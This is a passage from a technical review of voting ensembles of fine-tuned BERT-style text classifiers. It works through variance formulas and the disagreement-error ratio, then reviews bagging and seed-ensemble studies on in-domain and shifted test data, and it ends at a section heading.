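$$\hat{y}_{\text{soft}} = \arg\max_k \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(k \mid x).$$

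Suppose three models estimate the probability that a post is aggressive as 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10. Hard voting labels the post "aggressive" by two votes to one. Soft voting averages the probabilities to get 0.40, so it labels the post "not aggressive".

With three or more labels, soft voting can pick a label that no member ranked first. If one member gives three labels the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the second label has the largest total.

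Such cases are rare enough that the choice between hard and soft voting seldom matters for accuracy. Breiman tried both on every classification dataset, and the error rates were always virtually identical. He used decision trees, but the same probably holds for fine-tuned BERT models that give most texts a probability near 0 or 1, since adding up such probabilities is almost the same as counting votes. Soft voting has the practical advantage of producing an average probability, which a team needs to move the decision threshold.

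### The variance of an average

Take one text and one label, and let $p_1, \dots, p_M$ be the members' probabilities for that label. Suppose each varies with standard deviation $\sigma$ when the whole procedure is repeated, and that any two have correlation $\rho$. The variance of a sum is the sum of all variances and covariances. There are $M$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $M(M-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$, so

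$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_m\right) = \frac{M\sigma^2 + M(M-1)\rho\sigma^2}{M^2} = \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{M}.$$

Adding members shrinks only the part that is divided by $M$. With $\sigma = 0.20$ and $\rho = 0.6$, the standard deviation of the average changes as follows:

| Members | Correlation 0.6 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 0.165 | 0.089 |
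| 15 | 0.158 | 0.052 |
| Unlimited | 0.155 | 0 |

Combining fifteen correlated models reduces the standard deviation only from 0.20 to about 0.16, and the first five achieve most of that reduction. Forests of decision trees have the same limit. In *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures*, O'Connell (2026) derives an exact formula for their variance, in which one part shrinks as trees are added and another remains even with infinitely many.

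*Random Forests* defines $\rho$ as the correlation between two members' predictions for a single input, over repeated draws of the training data and of the random choices in training. This differs from how similar their predictions look across a test set. Once the training data are fixed, members trained with independent seeds or resamples are uncorrelated in this sense, because they share no remaining source of variation. The shared part $\rho\sigma^2$ is the variance due to which training set was collected. If every member starts from the same downloaded encoder, the quirks of that encoder's pretraining also belong to the shared part.

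So the effect of a vote on the spread depends on whether a team imagines retraining on the same data or on a new training set. In the example, the shared variance is $0.6 \times 0.04 = 0.024$ and the variance from seeds is 0.016. If the team retrains a single model on the same data, the probability varies with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.016}$, or 0.13. If it retrains a 15-member seed ensemble, the standard deviation is only 0.03. The ensemble removes most of the spread between seeds, but most of the uncertainty about what another training set would have produced remains.

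### Why the average bias stays the same

The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, so if every member's probability for a text is 0.3 too low in expectation, the ensemble's is also 0.3 too low, however many members it has. In one test described earlier, a DeBERTa model gave human-written texts an average score of 0.85 for being machine-written. If other runs gave those texts the same average score, averaging the runs would still give 0.85.

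Bagging can slightly increase bias. *Random Forests* notes that a tree trained on a resample typically has a larger bias than one trained on all the data, so any improvement from bagging trees comes only from lower variance.

For numerical predictions, lower variance at the same bias is always an improvement. Breiman proved that the squared error of an average is never larger than the average squared error of its members. Classification has no such guarantee, because correctness depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. Suppose runs on the same data give an aggressive post an average probability of 0.4, with the standard deviation of 0.13 given above. If the probabilities follow a bell curve, about 21% of single runs land above 0.5 and classify the post correctly. The average of 15 runs has a standard deviation of 0.03, so only about one ensemble in a thousand gets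 it right. If the average probability is 0.6 instead, averaging 15 runs raises the chance of a correct answer from 79% to 99.9%.

Breiman calls a training procedure "order-correct" for a text if, across repeated training, it gives the text its most probable true label more often than any other label. A vote over many such models is as accurate on that text as any classifier can be. Suppose identical-looking posts are truly aggressive 90% of the time, and 60% of training runs produce a model that labels them "aggressive". A single model is right with probability $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$, while a large vote always answers "aggressive" and is right with probability 0.90. Breiman warned that voting can make a poor classifier worse when the procedure is not order-correct.

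### Votes among members with overlapping errors

The classic argument for voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each juror is right independently with the same probability $p$ above one half, a majority of the jury becomes more reliable with every pair of jurors added. For an odd number of members $M$, the probability that the majority is right is

$$\sum_{k=(M+1)/2}^{M} \binom{M}{k} p^{k} (1-p)^{M-k}.$$

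With $p = 0.6$, this gives 65% for three members and 73% for nine.

To study voting without independence, Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, in *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, took three members, each right on exactly 6 of 10 items, and listed all 28 ways their correct answers could overlap. The vote's accuracy ranged from 40% to 90%. It was 90% when exactly two members were right on each of nine items, so that no correct vote was wasted. It was 40% when all three were right on the same four items and only one was right on each of the other six. Twelve of the 28 patterns did better than a vote of independent members, eleven gave 60%, the same as a single member, and five gave less than 60%.

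The same accounting works for larger ensembles. The invented numbers below describe a very large ensemble classifying 100 external texts, with two possible labels.

| Texts | Members wrong on each text | Errors by an average member | Errors by the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 20% | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 70% | 7 | 10 |
| 10 | All | 10 | 10 |
| **100** | | **21** | **20** |

The vote corrects all the errors on the 20 texts that only a minority of members get wrong. On the 10 texts that most members get wrong, it overrules the 30% that were right, so the net gain is one text.

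### The disagreement-error ratio

A team with a few trained members would like to know whether voting is worth its cost. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, measure the benefit by the ensemble improvement rate (EIR), the share of the average member's errors that the vote removes:

$$\text{EIR} = \frac{\text{average error of the members} - \text{error of the vote}}{\text{average error of the members}}.$$

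In the table, it is $(21-20)/21$, or about 0.05. They relate it to the disagreement-error ratio (DER), the rate at which two members disagree divided by the members' average error rate. Two members of the invented ensemble disagree on 10.6% of the texts on average, so its DER is $10.6/21$, or about 0.5.

With two labels, the ratio lies between 0 and 2. It is 0 if all members are identical. When two members disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so the ratio can approach 2 only if members are almost never wrong together. If each member had a 10% chance of being wrong on every text, independently of the others, the ratio would be 1.8.

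Some of the results need a condition called competence. Let $W$ be the share of members that are wrong on a text. An ensemble is competent if, for every $t$ from 0 to ½,

$$P\left(W \in [t, \tfrac{1}{2})\right) \ge P\left(W \in [\tfrac{1}{2}, 1-t]\right).$$

For example, when $t = 0.3$, texts that 30% to 50% of the members get wrong must be at least as common as texts that 50% to 70% get wrong. The same must hold for every value of $t$, so the right answer must win narrow votes at least as often as it loses them.

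Theisen and colleagues prove that a competent ensemble's vote never has a higher error rate than its members have on average. Without competence, the vote's error can be up to twice the average. For example, if 49% of the members are perfect and the other 51% are all wrong on the same tenth of the texts, the average error is 5.1%, but the vote is wrong on 10%. Competence is not necessary for a vote to help, though. The invented ensemble violates the condition at $t = 0.3$, and its vote still helps slightly.

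For competent ensembles with two labels, they also prove that

$$\text{DER} \ge \text{EIR} \ge \text{DER} - 1.$$

The upper bound has a simple explanation. A vote can correct a member only on a text where that member disagrees with the majority, and members disagree with the majority no more often than they disagree with each other. This half of the result doesn't require competence. The lower bound promises a gain only when the ratio exceeds 1. With $K$ labels it becomes

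$$\text{EIR} \ge \frac{2(K-1)}{K}\,\text{DER} - \frac{3K-4}{K},$$

so with three labels the ratio has to exceed 1.25 before the bound guarantees anything.

A team can measure disagreement on any amount of external text without labels, but it needs labels to measure the error rate and competence. With a labelled external sample, the team can count how many members are wrong on each text, then compare the number of texts that a minority of members gets wrong with the number that a majority gets wrong.

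### Twenty-five BERT models on seven tasks

Theisen and colleagues tested their theory on several kinds of ensemble, including 25 MultiBERTs that they fine-tuned on seven GLUE tasks. Sellam and colleagues had pretrained these BERT models with different seeds, so they should disagree more than the members of an ordinary seed ensemble, which share one pretrained encoder. But the disagreement-error ratio was below 1 on every task, and voting improved results only slightly. Competence held on five tasks. It failed by a small margin on MRPC and SST, which Theisen and colleagues think may be noise from small test sets.

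They explain the low ratios by interpolation, which means fitting the training data without errors. They trained image classifiers of many widths and batch sizes, and every ensemble with a ratio below 1 consisted of interpolating models. In another experiment, they bagged simpler classifiers and increased the number of adjustable weights in each. The ratio and the gain from voting peaked when the members had just enough weights to fit the training data without errors, then fell as they gained more weights. Decision trees stop growing once they make no training errors, so they never pass that point, which may be why forests of trees benefit so much from voting. An ensemble of film-review classifiers that did not interpolate also had a ratio above 1 and a large gain.

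If this explanation applies to BERT, Mosbach and colleagues' remedy for failed runs, which is to train until the training error is almost zero, reduces the benefit of voting because it comes close to interpolation. But that is not a reason to stop training early. The improvement rate is relative to the members' own errors, so an ensemble of worse models can improve more and still be less accurate than an ensemble of better ones.

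The evidence for BERT is indirect. Theisen and colleagues argue that such a large model can easily interpolate such small datasets, but they did not vary the size of BERT or the length of training to see whether the ratio changed. MNLI, by contrast, has hundreds of thousands of training pairs, and a few passes through them probably leave some training errors. Shared training examples and similar pretraining text could make ensemble members err on the same texts even if they don't fit the training data perfectly.

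### A vote among the 100 runs on MNLI

In McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs of a single popular recipe, two runs disagreed on 6.9% of the MNLI examples, and the average error was about 16%. The disagreement-error ratio is therefore about 0.43, so a vote can remove at most 43% of the errors, raising accuracy from about 84% to no more than 91%.

A majority vote cannot correct the 526 examples out of 9,815 that every run got wrong. Soft voting could correct one of them only if the runs were split between the two wrong labels and mostly ranked the right label a close second. A vote that failed only on those 526 examples would be 95% accurate, but the runs disagree too rarely for a vote to reach that accuracy, so the lack of disagreement is the stricter limit.

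Even 91% is optimistic, because voting would reach it only if the runs were almost evenly divided on every example they disagree about, with the right answer getting slightly more votes each time. But there were only 8 examples on which exactly half of the runs were right.

Kim, Theisen and colleagues (2024), in *How many classifiers do we need?*, offer a way to predict a large vote from as few as three members. For two labels and many members, their estimate simplifies to

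$$\text{error of the vote} \approx \frac{4}{3}\left(\text{average error} - \frac{\text{disagreement}}{2}\right).$$

Theisen and colleagues found the factor 4/3 empirically in image classifiers and conjecture that it is an upper limit for independently trained networks that interpolate. On their image tasks, the predictions were very close to the measured errors. The estimate shows a gain only if the disagreement-error ratio is above one half. For MNLI, the estimate is 16.7%, and the extra term for a third label would raise it slightly. Since an ensemble of BERT models was competent on MNLI in their test, a vote should not actually do worse than a single run. A gain of a point or less seems much more likely than one near seven.

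### A vote among the same runs on HANS

On the HANS pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", the runs' average accuracy was 19%. If each of 15 members has an independent 19% chance of being right about a pair, the chance that at least eight are right is

$$\sum_{k=8}^{15}\binom{15}{k}\,0.19^{k}\,0.81^{15-k} \approx 0.003.$$

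The vote would be correct about 0.3% of the time. The next table shows the same calculation for all five types of lexical-overlap pair that the shortcut gets wrong.

| Type | Average accuracy of a run | Calculated accuracy of a vote of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 19% | 0.3% |
| Preposition | 41% | 24% |
| Relative clause | 33% | 8% |
| Conjunction | 45% | 35% |
| Passive | 1% | 0% |

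A vote lowers accuracy on every type of pair where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and raises it where the shortcut gives the right one. The runs averaged 83% on the hardest type of the second kind in the same group, and a vote of 15 would bring that close to 100%. A score for HANS as a whole could therefore hide a large change in behaviour.

The calculation assumes that members are independent and that all pairs of one type are equally hard. Independence is reasonable for any single pair, because runs with separate seeds share only the encoder and the data, which are fixed here. Equal difficulty is more doubtful. If every run were right on the same 19% of the pairs and wrong on the rest, a vote would also score 19%. In the best case for a very large ensemble, slightly more than half of the runs are right on each of 38% of the pairs and none is right on the others, so the vote scores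 38%. Finding where the true figure lies between these extremes would require each run's individual answers, which the published averages do not provide.

Differences in quality between runs would not make the vote accurate. One run reached 66% on the swapped sentences, but the standard deviation between runs was 17 points, so the average accuracy of 15 randomly chosen members would have a standard deviation of only $17/\sqrt{15}$, or 4.4 points. Even an unusually good draw, with members averaging 28%, would score only about 3% by majority vote if the pairs were equally hard. The vote can do even worse if it is taken before the labels are merged. The runs choose among three labels, and HANS counts both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "does not follow". If seven members answer "entailment", five "neutral" and three "contradiction", a vote over three labels gives "entailment", although eight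 of the 15 members rejected it. Merging the two labels before counting would give "does not follow".

If each member has a 19% chance of being right on every pair, competence fails completely, because 81% of the members are wrong on each pair and there are no pairs with a narrow correct majority to offset this. Kim and colleagues describe the simplest version of this situation, in which a quarter of the members always give the right label and the rest always give the wrong one, so the vote is wrong on every item. Theisen and colleagues found that competence held on shifted and corrupted versions of their image data, so it does not always fail when the dataset changes, but it does fail when a shortcut misleads most of the runs.

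Under these assumptions, two teams that each trained a 15-member ensemble would get nearly the same score on the swapped sentences, whereas two single runs could differ by tens of points. Voting would remove almost all of the spread, but only because the ensembles would be consistently wrong on sentences that single runs sometimes get right.

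## Bagging and seed ensembles tested on data from the same source

When the test data comes from the same source as the training data, a vote over several fine-tuned models usually scores somewhat higher than a single model does on average, and its score varies less between runs. Most of this benefit comes from training the models with different seeds. Bagging also resamples the training data for each model, which adds little and, on a small dataset, can make the ensemble worse than one model trained on all the data.

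### One hundred BERT models for aggressive posts

The most direct test on BERT comes from Risch and Krestel's entry to the 2020 competition on aggressive posts in English, Hindi and Bangla. Each language had two tasks. One was to label posts as not aggressive, covertly aggressive or overtly aggressive, and the other was to identify gender-based attacks. Their ensembles of 15 to 25 BERT models, combined by soft voting, came first in five of the six contests. The largest lead was 4.4 points of weighted F1, on the three-label task in English. These results don't show how much the voting contributed, because the teams' systems also differed in other ways.

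Risch and Krestel trained 100 models that differed only in the seed. As in their other runs, the seed also determined which 10% of the training posts were held back for early stopping. For every ensemble size from 1 to 50, they drew 1,000 random combinations of these models and averaged the combinations' scores on the competition's validation set of about 1,000 posts. The average rose until the ensembles had 10 to 15 members and then hardly changed. The experiment can't show how much large ensembles vary when all their members are retrained, because two random sets of 50 out of the same 100 models share about 25 members.

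Risch and Krestel put the gain at about two points of F1 in their introduction and conclusion, but at about four points where they describe this experiment, so its size is unclear. They also note that the 100 models seemed undertrained because early stopping ended the runs too soon. This is likely, because the learning rate was supposed to rise for the first three epochs, or about 240 batches on the English posts, but a run stopped after 80 batches without improvement. Some runs may therefore have ended before the learning rate reached its peak. Theisen and colleagues found that voting tends to correct more errors when the members have not fully fitted the training data, so better-trained models would probably gain less than four points.

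Risch and Krestel call their method bagging, but they trained each member on a random 90% of the posts, without repeats, rather than on a bootstrap sample. Two members therefore share about 90% of their training posts, compared with about 63% for two bootstrap samples. This makes their ensembles closer to seed ensembles than to bagging as Breiman defined it.

### How many members are enough

Bornheim, Grieger and Bialonski (2021), in *FHAC at GermEval 2021*, repeated the experiment on 3,226 German Facebook comments. Each comment could be toxic, engaging (for example, by giving reasons or showing respect), fact-claiming, or any combination of these. They fine-tuned large German versions of BERT and ELECTRA, again varying the output layer's starting weights and the 10% held back for early stopping. They used five-fold cross-validation, which means testing on each fifth of the comments after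 training on the other four. Scores rose most as ensembles grew to 15 members and continued to rise slowly after that. Beyond 30 members, there was no meaningful difference between ensembles of BERT models, ELECTRA models or half of each.

The variance formula from the previous section predicts a curve like this. An ensemble of $M$ members removes a share

$$1-\frac{1}{M}$$

of the variance that voting can remove. That is 50% with two members, 80% with five, 90% with ten, 93% with fifteen and 98% with fifty. F1 does not follow the formula exactly, but it gives a useful estimate. If the total possible gain is four points, going from 5 members to 15 adds about half a point, and going from 15 to 50 adds about 0.2 points, or roughly two posts in a thousand.

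Training the extra members takes little computing time. Risch and Krestel's experiment took about seven hours on two consumer graphics cards, or about eight minutes of one card's time per model. Using the members is more expensive, because each one has to process every new text. At Valdes Gonzalez's estimate of $5 to $33 per million texts for one encoder, 15 encoders would cost $75 to $495. That range overlaps with the cost of prompting a large commercial model and is well above the $20 that Piccolo and colleagues paid for a decision model. Five members give most of the benefit of 15 at a third of the running cost.

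### Different seeds or different data

Risch and Krestel also tested whether the gain came from the different starting weights or the different data splits. They compared four kinds of ensemble:

- **Both vary:** every member has its own starting weights and its own 90% of the data.
- **Only the weights vary:** all members share one data split.
- **Only the data vary:** all members start from the same output layer.
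- **Neither varies:** all members are identical, so voting changes nothing.

Varying the starting weights produced most of the gain, and varying the data produced less. But the starting weights were completely new while the data changed only mildly, so the comparison doesn't show what effect true bootstrap samples would have. Some of the gain credited to the weights may also have come from the order of examples and dropout, which normally change with the seed. Risch and Krestel must have fixed both in the last condition, because its members were identical, but they don't specify whether order and dropout otherwise varied with the weights, the data, or both.

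Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Fine-Tuning for Improved Bias and Variance for Large Pretrained Language Models*, measured the two sources of variation separately. For each task they made five versions of the training set and trained a model on each version with five seeds, for a total of 25 models. If $S$ is the training set, $O$ stands for the random choices during training, and $p$ is the predicted probability for a text, the total variance splits into two parts:

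$$\mathrm{Var}(p) = \mathbb{E}_S\left[\mathrm{Var}_O(p \mid S)\right] + \mathrm{Var}_S\left(\mathbb{E}_O[p \mid S]\right).$$

The first part is the variance between seeds on the same training set, averaged over the training sets. The second is the variance between training sets after averaging over the seeds. The table shows both for the larger RoBERTa on six SuperGLUE tasks, multiplied by 1,000. The last column is a correction that Wang and colleagues did not make. Each training set's average covers only five seeds, so it still varies by chance, with about a fifth of the variance between seeds. The second part would therefore be about that large even if the choice of training set made no difference.

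| Task | Training examples | Variance between seeds | Variance between training sets | Expected from five seeds by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 7,541 | 6.2 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| WiC | 4,800 | 10.1 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| MultiRC | 4,080 | 10.5 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| RTE | 2,000 | 11.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| COPA (choosing a cause or effect) | 320 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| CB (is the writer committed to a claim?) | 200 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

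Seeds caused more variance than training sets on every task. After the correction, only BoolQ showed a clear effect of the training set. But the five training sets appear to be different 80/20 splits of the same collection, so any two share most of their examples. Newly collected data would probably change the models more.

Wang and colleagues suggest using at least as many members as the variance between seeds divided by the variance between training sets. For RTE, this ratio is 5.3, so an ensemble would need six members. But the ratio depends on how many seeds a team uses to estimate the variances. When the training set matters little, the chance component alone pushes the ratio towards five if the team uses five seeds, and would push it towards twenty on the same task if the team used twenty.

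### True bootstrap samples

Islam, Khosla and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Bagging Methods for Language Models*, did use bootstrap samples. They tested RoBERTa, DeBERTa and two sizes of GPT-2, a model that generates text, on BoolQ, CB and RTE. To find out whether bagging reduces the spread, they needed several ensembles that had each learned from a different dataset, but they had only one dataset per task. They solved this with a "double bootstrap":

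1. Draw several bootstrap samples from the training data, and treat each as if it were a separate dataset.
2. Train one model on each of these samples.
3. Draw several further bootstrap samples from each first-level sample, train a model on every one, and combine those models by soft voting.
4. Compare how much the scores of the single models vary with how much the scores of the ensembles vary.

Averaged over 12 combinations of model and task, the standard deviation of accuracy was 4.7 points for single models and 3.5 for ensembles. Ensembles had a lower standard deviation in nine combinations, the same in one and a higher one in two. They improved average accuracy in only six of the 12.

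The test sets were very small. SuperGLUE does not publish its test labels, so Islam and colleagues tested on half of each validation set. That left about 1,600 examples for BoolQ, 139 for RTE and 28 for CB. On CB, one more correct answer raises accuracy by 3.6 points. If two equally good models disagreed on 20% of the examples, test-set noise alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 6 points on CB, 2.7 on RTE and 0.8 on BoolQ. The single models' standard deviations on CB were between 3.4 and 7.3 points, so noise could account for nearly all of them. Both increases in spread were on CB, including the largest change, from 4.5 to 13.8 points for DeBERTa.

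The BoolQ results are more informative. Bagging lowered the standard deviation for all four models, most of all for RoBERTa, where it fell from 6.4 to 1.3 points. Average accuracy rose by one or two points for two models and fell by as much for the other two.

Islam and colleagues also report the accuracy of single models trained on the full training set, so readers can see how much resampling reduced accuracy. The table lists these scores alongside the double bootstrap scores for the three models with results on every task.

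| Model and task | One model, all the data | Average model, one bootstrap sample | Average ensemble, double bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, BoolQ | 82% | 79% | 80% |
| RoBERTa, CB | 93% | 71% | 79% |
| RoBERTa, RTE | 71% | 65% | 71% |
| GPT-2 XL, BoolQ | 78% | 71% | 69% |
| GPT-2 XL, CB | 82% | 74% | 70% |
| GPT-2 XL, RTE | 78% | 71% | 74% |
| DeBERTa, BoolQ | 88% | 60% | 62% |
| DeBERTa, CB | 61% | 60% | 40% |
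| DeBERTa, RTE | 91% | 51% | 52% |

In every row, the average model trained on a bootstrap sample did worse than the model trained on all the data. Voting made up for the loss only for RoBERTa on RTE. DeBERTa's runs on bootstrap samples seem to have failed, doing little better than guessing on RTE, where the full-data model reached 91%. On CB, the ensembles' macro-F1 was 20%, about what a classifier would get by giving every text the same label and being right 40% of the time. The six improvements include two small ones for DeBERTa, on BoolQ and RTE, that came from these apparently failed runs.

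The table is somewhat unfair to bagging. Resampling a resample loses more data, so each ensemble member trained on only about 47% of the distinct training examples, compared with 63% in ordinary bagging. The full-data column also contains a single run per task. But bagging also did worse in another of Islam and colleagues' experiments, which didn't use the second resampling. A vote by two copies of GPT-2 Large, each trained on an ordinary bootstrap sample, averaged 76.8% over the three tasks, compared with 81.2% for one copy trained on all the data.

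That comparison was part of a larger experiment with over 100 configurations, which tested whether several small models beat one large model with the same total number of weights. At each of four sizes, from 304 million to 1.56 billion weights, a single model was among the best three, and Islam and colleagues concluded that their ensembles were at best about equal to single models. At the larger sizes, the ensembles that did outperform single models combined different pretrained models. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, similarly argue that a larger single network can match the benefits of an ensemble. For a team with enough compute to run five small encoders, one encoder five times the size is therefore also worth trying, though larger models are more prone to failed runs on small datasets.

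### Why resampling can cost more than it gains

The usual explanation is that each member of a bagged ensemble is trained on fewer distinct examples. For this reason, *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), which popularised seed ensembles of neural networks, used the full training set for every member. Decision trees need resampling or another source of randomness because a standard tree-growing procedure always produces the same tree from the same data, whereas neural networks already differ because of their seeds. According to *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024), bagging can even produce an ensemble worse than one network trained on all the data.

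Kim and colleagues' estimate of a large vote's error, from the previous section, makes the trade-off more precise. With two labels, the average error minus half the disagreement rate is the rate at which two members are both wrong, so the estimate becomes

$$\text{error of the vote} \approx \frac{4}{3}\,P(\text{two members are both wrong}).$$

Resampling makes each ensemble member wrong more often, so it helps only if it also makes two members less likely to be wrong on the same text. Suppose members trained on all the data each have an error rate of 20%, and any two are both wrong on 14% of texts. They then disagree on 12%. If training on bootstrap samples raises each member's error rate to 23%, two members must disagree on more than 18% of texts before the vote improves. More disagreement alone is not evidence that resampling works, because less accurate models usually disagree more.

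Lost data may not be the full explanation. In *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) adjusted for the share of distinct examples and still found no benefit from bootstrapping over simpler methods. This fits the evidence from BERT that seeds already produce most of the useful variety. If so, enlarging the resamples until they contain nearly all the examples would avoid the loss but still add little. However, Nixon and colleagues tested small ensembles on problems with little noise, and labels such as "aggressive" are often noisy. Resampling might help more with such labels, because each mislabelled post would be missing from about a third of the members' training sets.

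Resampling can also help estimate uncertainty. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022) point out that the members of a seed ensemble all learn from the same data, so their disagreement reflects only the randomness of training, not how much the predictions could change with another training set. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) also examines which sources of uncertainty a seed ensemble captures. Training every member on all the data usually gives the most accurate vote, but estimating how much the results depend on the particular texts collected requires varying the data as well.

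### Choosing the members

After measuring the variance, Wang and colleagues built ensembles of five selected models rather than including every model they had trained. During each training run, they repeatedly raised the learning rate after it had fallen, which moved the model to a new solution. They saved the versions that did best on validation data, then used a pruning procedure to choose which of these to keep. They preferred this method to plain bagging because it had worked better in their earlier experiments.

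| Task | Single runs, average accuracy (95% interval) | Selected ensembles (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 85.4 (±0.3) | 85.7 (±0.4) |
| WiC | 70.7 (±1.7) | 71.3 (±0.4) |
| RTE | 83.7 (±0.9) | 85.6 (±1.1) |
| MultiRC | 79.1 (±10.7) | 82.5 (±1.3) |
| CB | 81.1 (±9.9) | 92.2 (±1.4) |
| COPA | 81.6 (±11.9) | 93.6 (±0.5) |

The large gains are all on tasks where single runs varied widely, probably because some runs failed. On MultiRC, for example, single runs averaged an F1 of 74.7 and the ensembles averaged 82.2, while the best single run reached 85.4. Discarding failed runs and training replacements would probably have produced much of the same gain. On the three tasks with stable runs, the ensembles gained 0.3 to 1.9 points. Wang and colleagues did not repeat their variance measurement on the finished ensembles, so the narrower intervals are the only direct evidence that voting made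 the results more stable.

On a clinical dataset where a model has to identify how events are related in time, increasing a plain bagging ensemble from 1 member to 10 also raised F1 more for rare labels, with 140 to 244 examples, than for common ones, with more than 2,000. If this holds for other datasets, voting should improve macro-F1 more than accuracy or weighted F1, because macro-F1 gives every label equal weight.

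Pineda Arango, Janowski and colleagues (2024) studied selection on a larger scale in *Ensembling Finetuned Language Models for Text Classification*. They used LoRA to fine-tune five pretrained models, including BERT and GPT-2, on six datasets, varying the learning rate and the size of the added matrices. This produced up to 125 models per dataset, which differed in more than the seed but all trained on the same texts. The researchers repeated everything with 10% of the training data, which was 2,000 to 4,300 texts for three of the datasets.

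They compared the single model with the best validation score, a vote by all the models, and a greedy selection. The greedy method builds an ensemble by repeatedly adding the model that most improves the ensemble's validation score. The table gives the test error in percent for the models trained on 10% of the data.

| Dataset | Training texts (about) | Best single model | Vote by all models | 5 greedy choices | 50 greedy choices |
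|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2,000 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Tweet (sentiment) | 2,700 | 23.1 | 21.1 | 21.0 | 20.5 |
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 4,300 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| News (topics) | 9,600 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| SetFit (inference) | 39,000 | 13.4 | 14.5 | 12.6 | 12.5 |
| DBpedia (topics) | 45,000 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Ensembles built from fifty greedy choices made fewer errors than the best single model on every dataset, 9% fewer on average. With all the training data, the average reduction was 5%, so voting helped more when data were scarce. Five choices were almost as good as fifty. Across both amounts of data, the vote by all models was worse than the best single model in 9 of 12 cases, presumably because many of the settings produced poor models. This contradicts the statement by Pineda Arango and colleagues that every method except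 random selection consistently beat the best single model.

They also report that ensembles trained on 10% of the data sometimes beat the best single model trained on all of it. This happened on SetFit and DBpedia, the two datasets where they trained only 25 models on all the data, compared with 100 and 65 on 10%. The ensembles may therefore have done better because of a wider search for good settings rather than because of voting. Greedy selection also needs enough validation data. The full versions of these datasets have at least 5,000 validation texts, and with a few hundred, greedy selection could easily pick models that did well by luck.

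### Test data from another platform and another year

Two of these studies also include results on data that differed from the training data. In the competition Risch and Krestel entered, 21% of the Hindi training posts were overtly aggressive, compared with 57% of the Hindi test posts. They presume that the organisers took the test posts from another platform. Their ensemble still scored a weighted F1 of 81.3, slightly above its score in English.

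That score is weak evidence about transfer between platforms. The ensemble recognised 86% of the overtly aggressive posts but only 72% to 73% of the others, and the test set had a larger share of overtly aggressive posts than the training set, which raised its accuracy. Its accuracy was about 80%, but it would have been about 75% with the training set's mix of labels and the same success rate on each label. Risch and Krestel also report no score for a single model on this test set, so their first place in Hindi can't show that voting helped with the change of platform.

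Bornheim and colleagues' ensembles scored lower on their competition's test set than in cross-validation. Ensembles of 50 models averaged 0.760 to 0.768 in cross-validation. The final ensembles, with 60 to 400 models trained on more of the data, scored 0.717 to 0.727 on the test set after a software error in one of them was corrected. Each score is a close variant of macro-F1, averaged over the three labels.

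The training and test comments came from the same Facebook page, which belongs to a German political talk show, but the training comments date from January to July 2019 and the test comments from September to December 2020 (Risch, Stoll and colleagues, 2021, *Overview of the GermEval 2021 Shared Task*). The organisers avoided a random split so that the two sets would not share the same vocabulary. Six annotators labelled the test comments, compared with four for the training comments. The kinds of toxic comment also changed, with sarcasm rising from 13% to 27% of all comments and discrimination from 3% to 13%. The organisers then removed 148 test comments to make the shares of the three main labels similar to those in the training data, so label shift can explain little of the fall.

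The fall was concentrated in one label:

| Label | 50 models, cross-validation | 400 models, test set |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 72.6 | 71.6 |
| Engaging | 78.0 | 69.9 |
| Fact-claiming | 78.4 | 76.3 |

With 944 test comments, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so only the drop for "engaging" is clearly larger than noise. This is surprising because the mix of toxic comments changed a great deal, more than the mix of engaging ones did.

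Bornheim and colleagues do not report single-model scores on the test set, but *ur-iw-hnt at GermEval 2021* (Tran and Kruschwitz, 2021) does for the toxic label. Tran and Kruschwitz trained ten models of different types, one of which failed. The other nine averaged 64.5 on held-out training comments and 64.8 on the test set, so single models did not score lower on the test set for this label either. A vote by the nine scored 68.3 on the test set, well above their average but the same as the best of them. Neither study reports single-model test scores for "engaging", where the ensembles lost eight points, so it is unknown whether voting made the loss smaller.

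## Seed ensembles tested on data from a different source

Much of the good reputation of ensembles on unfamiliar data comes from networks trained from scratch. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared ensembles of ten networks with several other ways of making a classifier's probabilities more trustworthy. Every method lost accuracy as they distorted photographs more heavily, but ensembles stayed the most accurate on two standard image collections. Five networks were enough for most of the benefit.

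Their text experiment measured confidence instead. They trained a small recurrent network, an older design that reads a text word by word, on messages from ten internet discussion groups, then tested it on messages from ten others. None of the network's ten labels could be right for these new messages, so a good classifier should be unsure about all of them. Only the ensembles were consistently less sure about the new groups than about the familiar ones. This is useful to a team that wants to pass doubtful texts to a person, but it isn't evidence that a vote labels texts from a new source more accurately. These networks also started from unrelated random weights, whereas fine-tuned classifiers usually start from the same pretrained ones.

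### DistilBERT on toxic comments and product reviews

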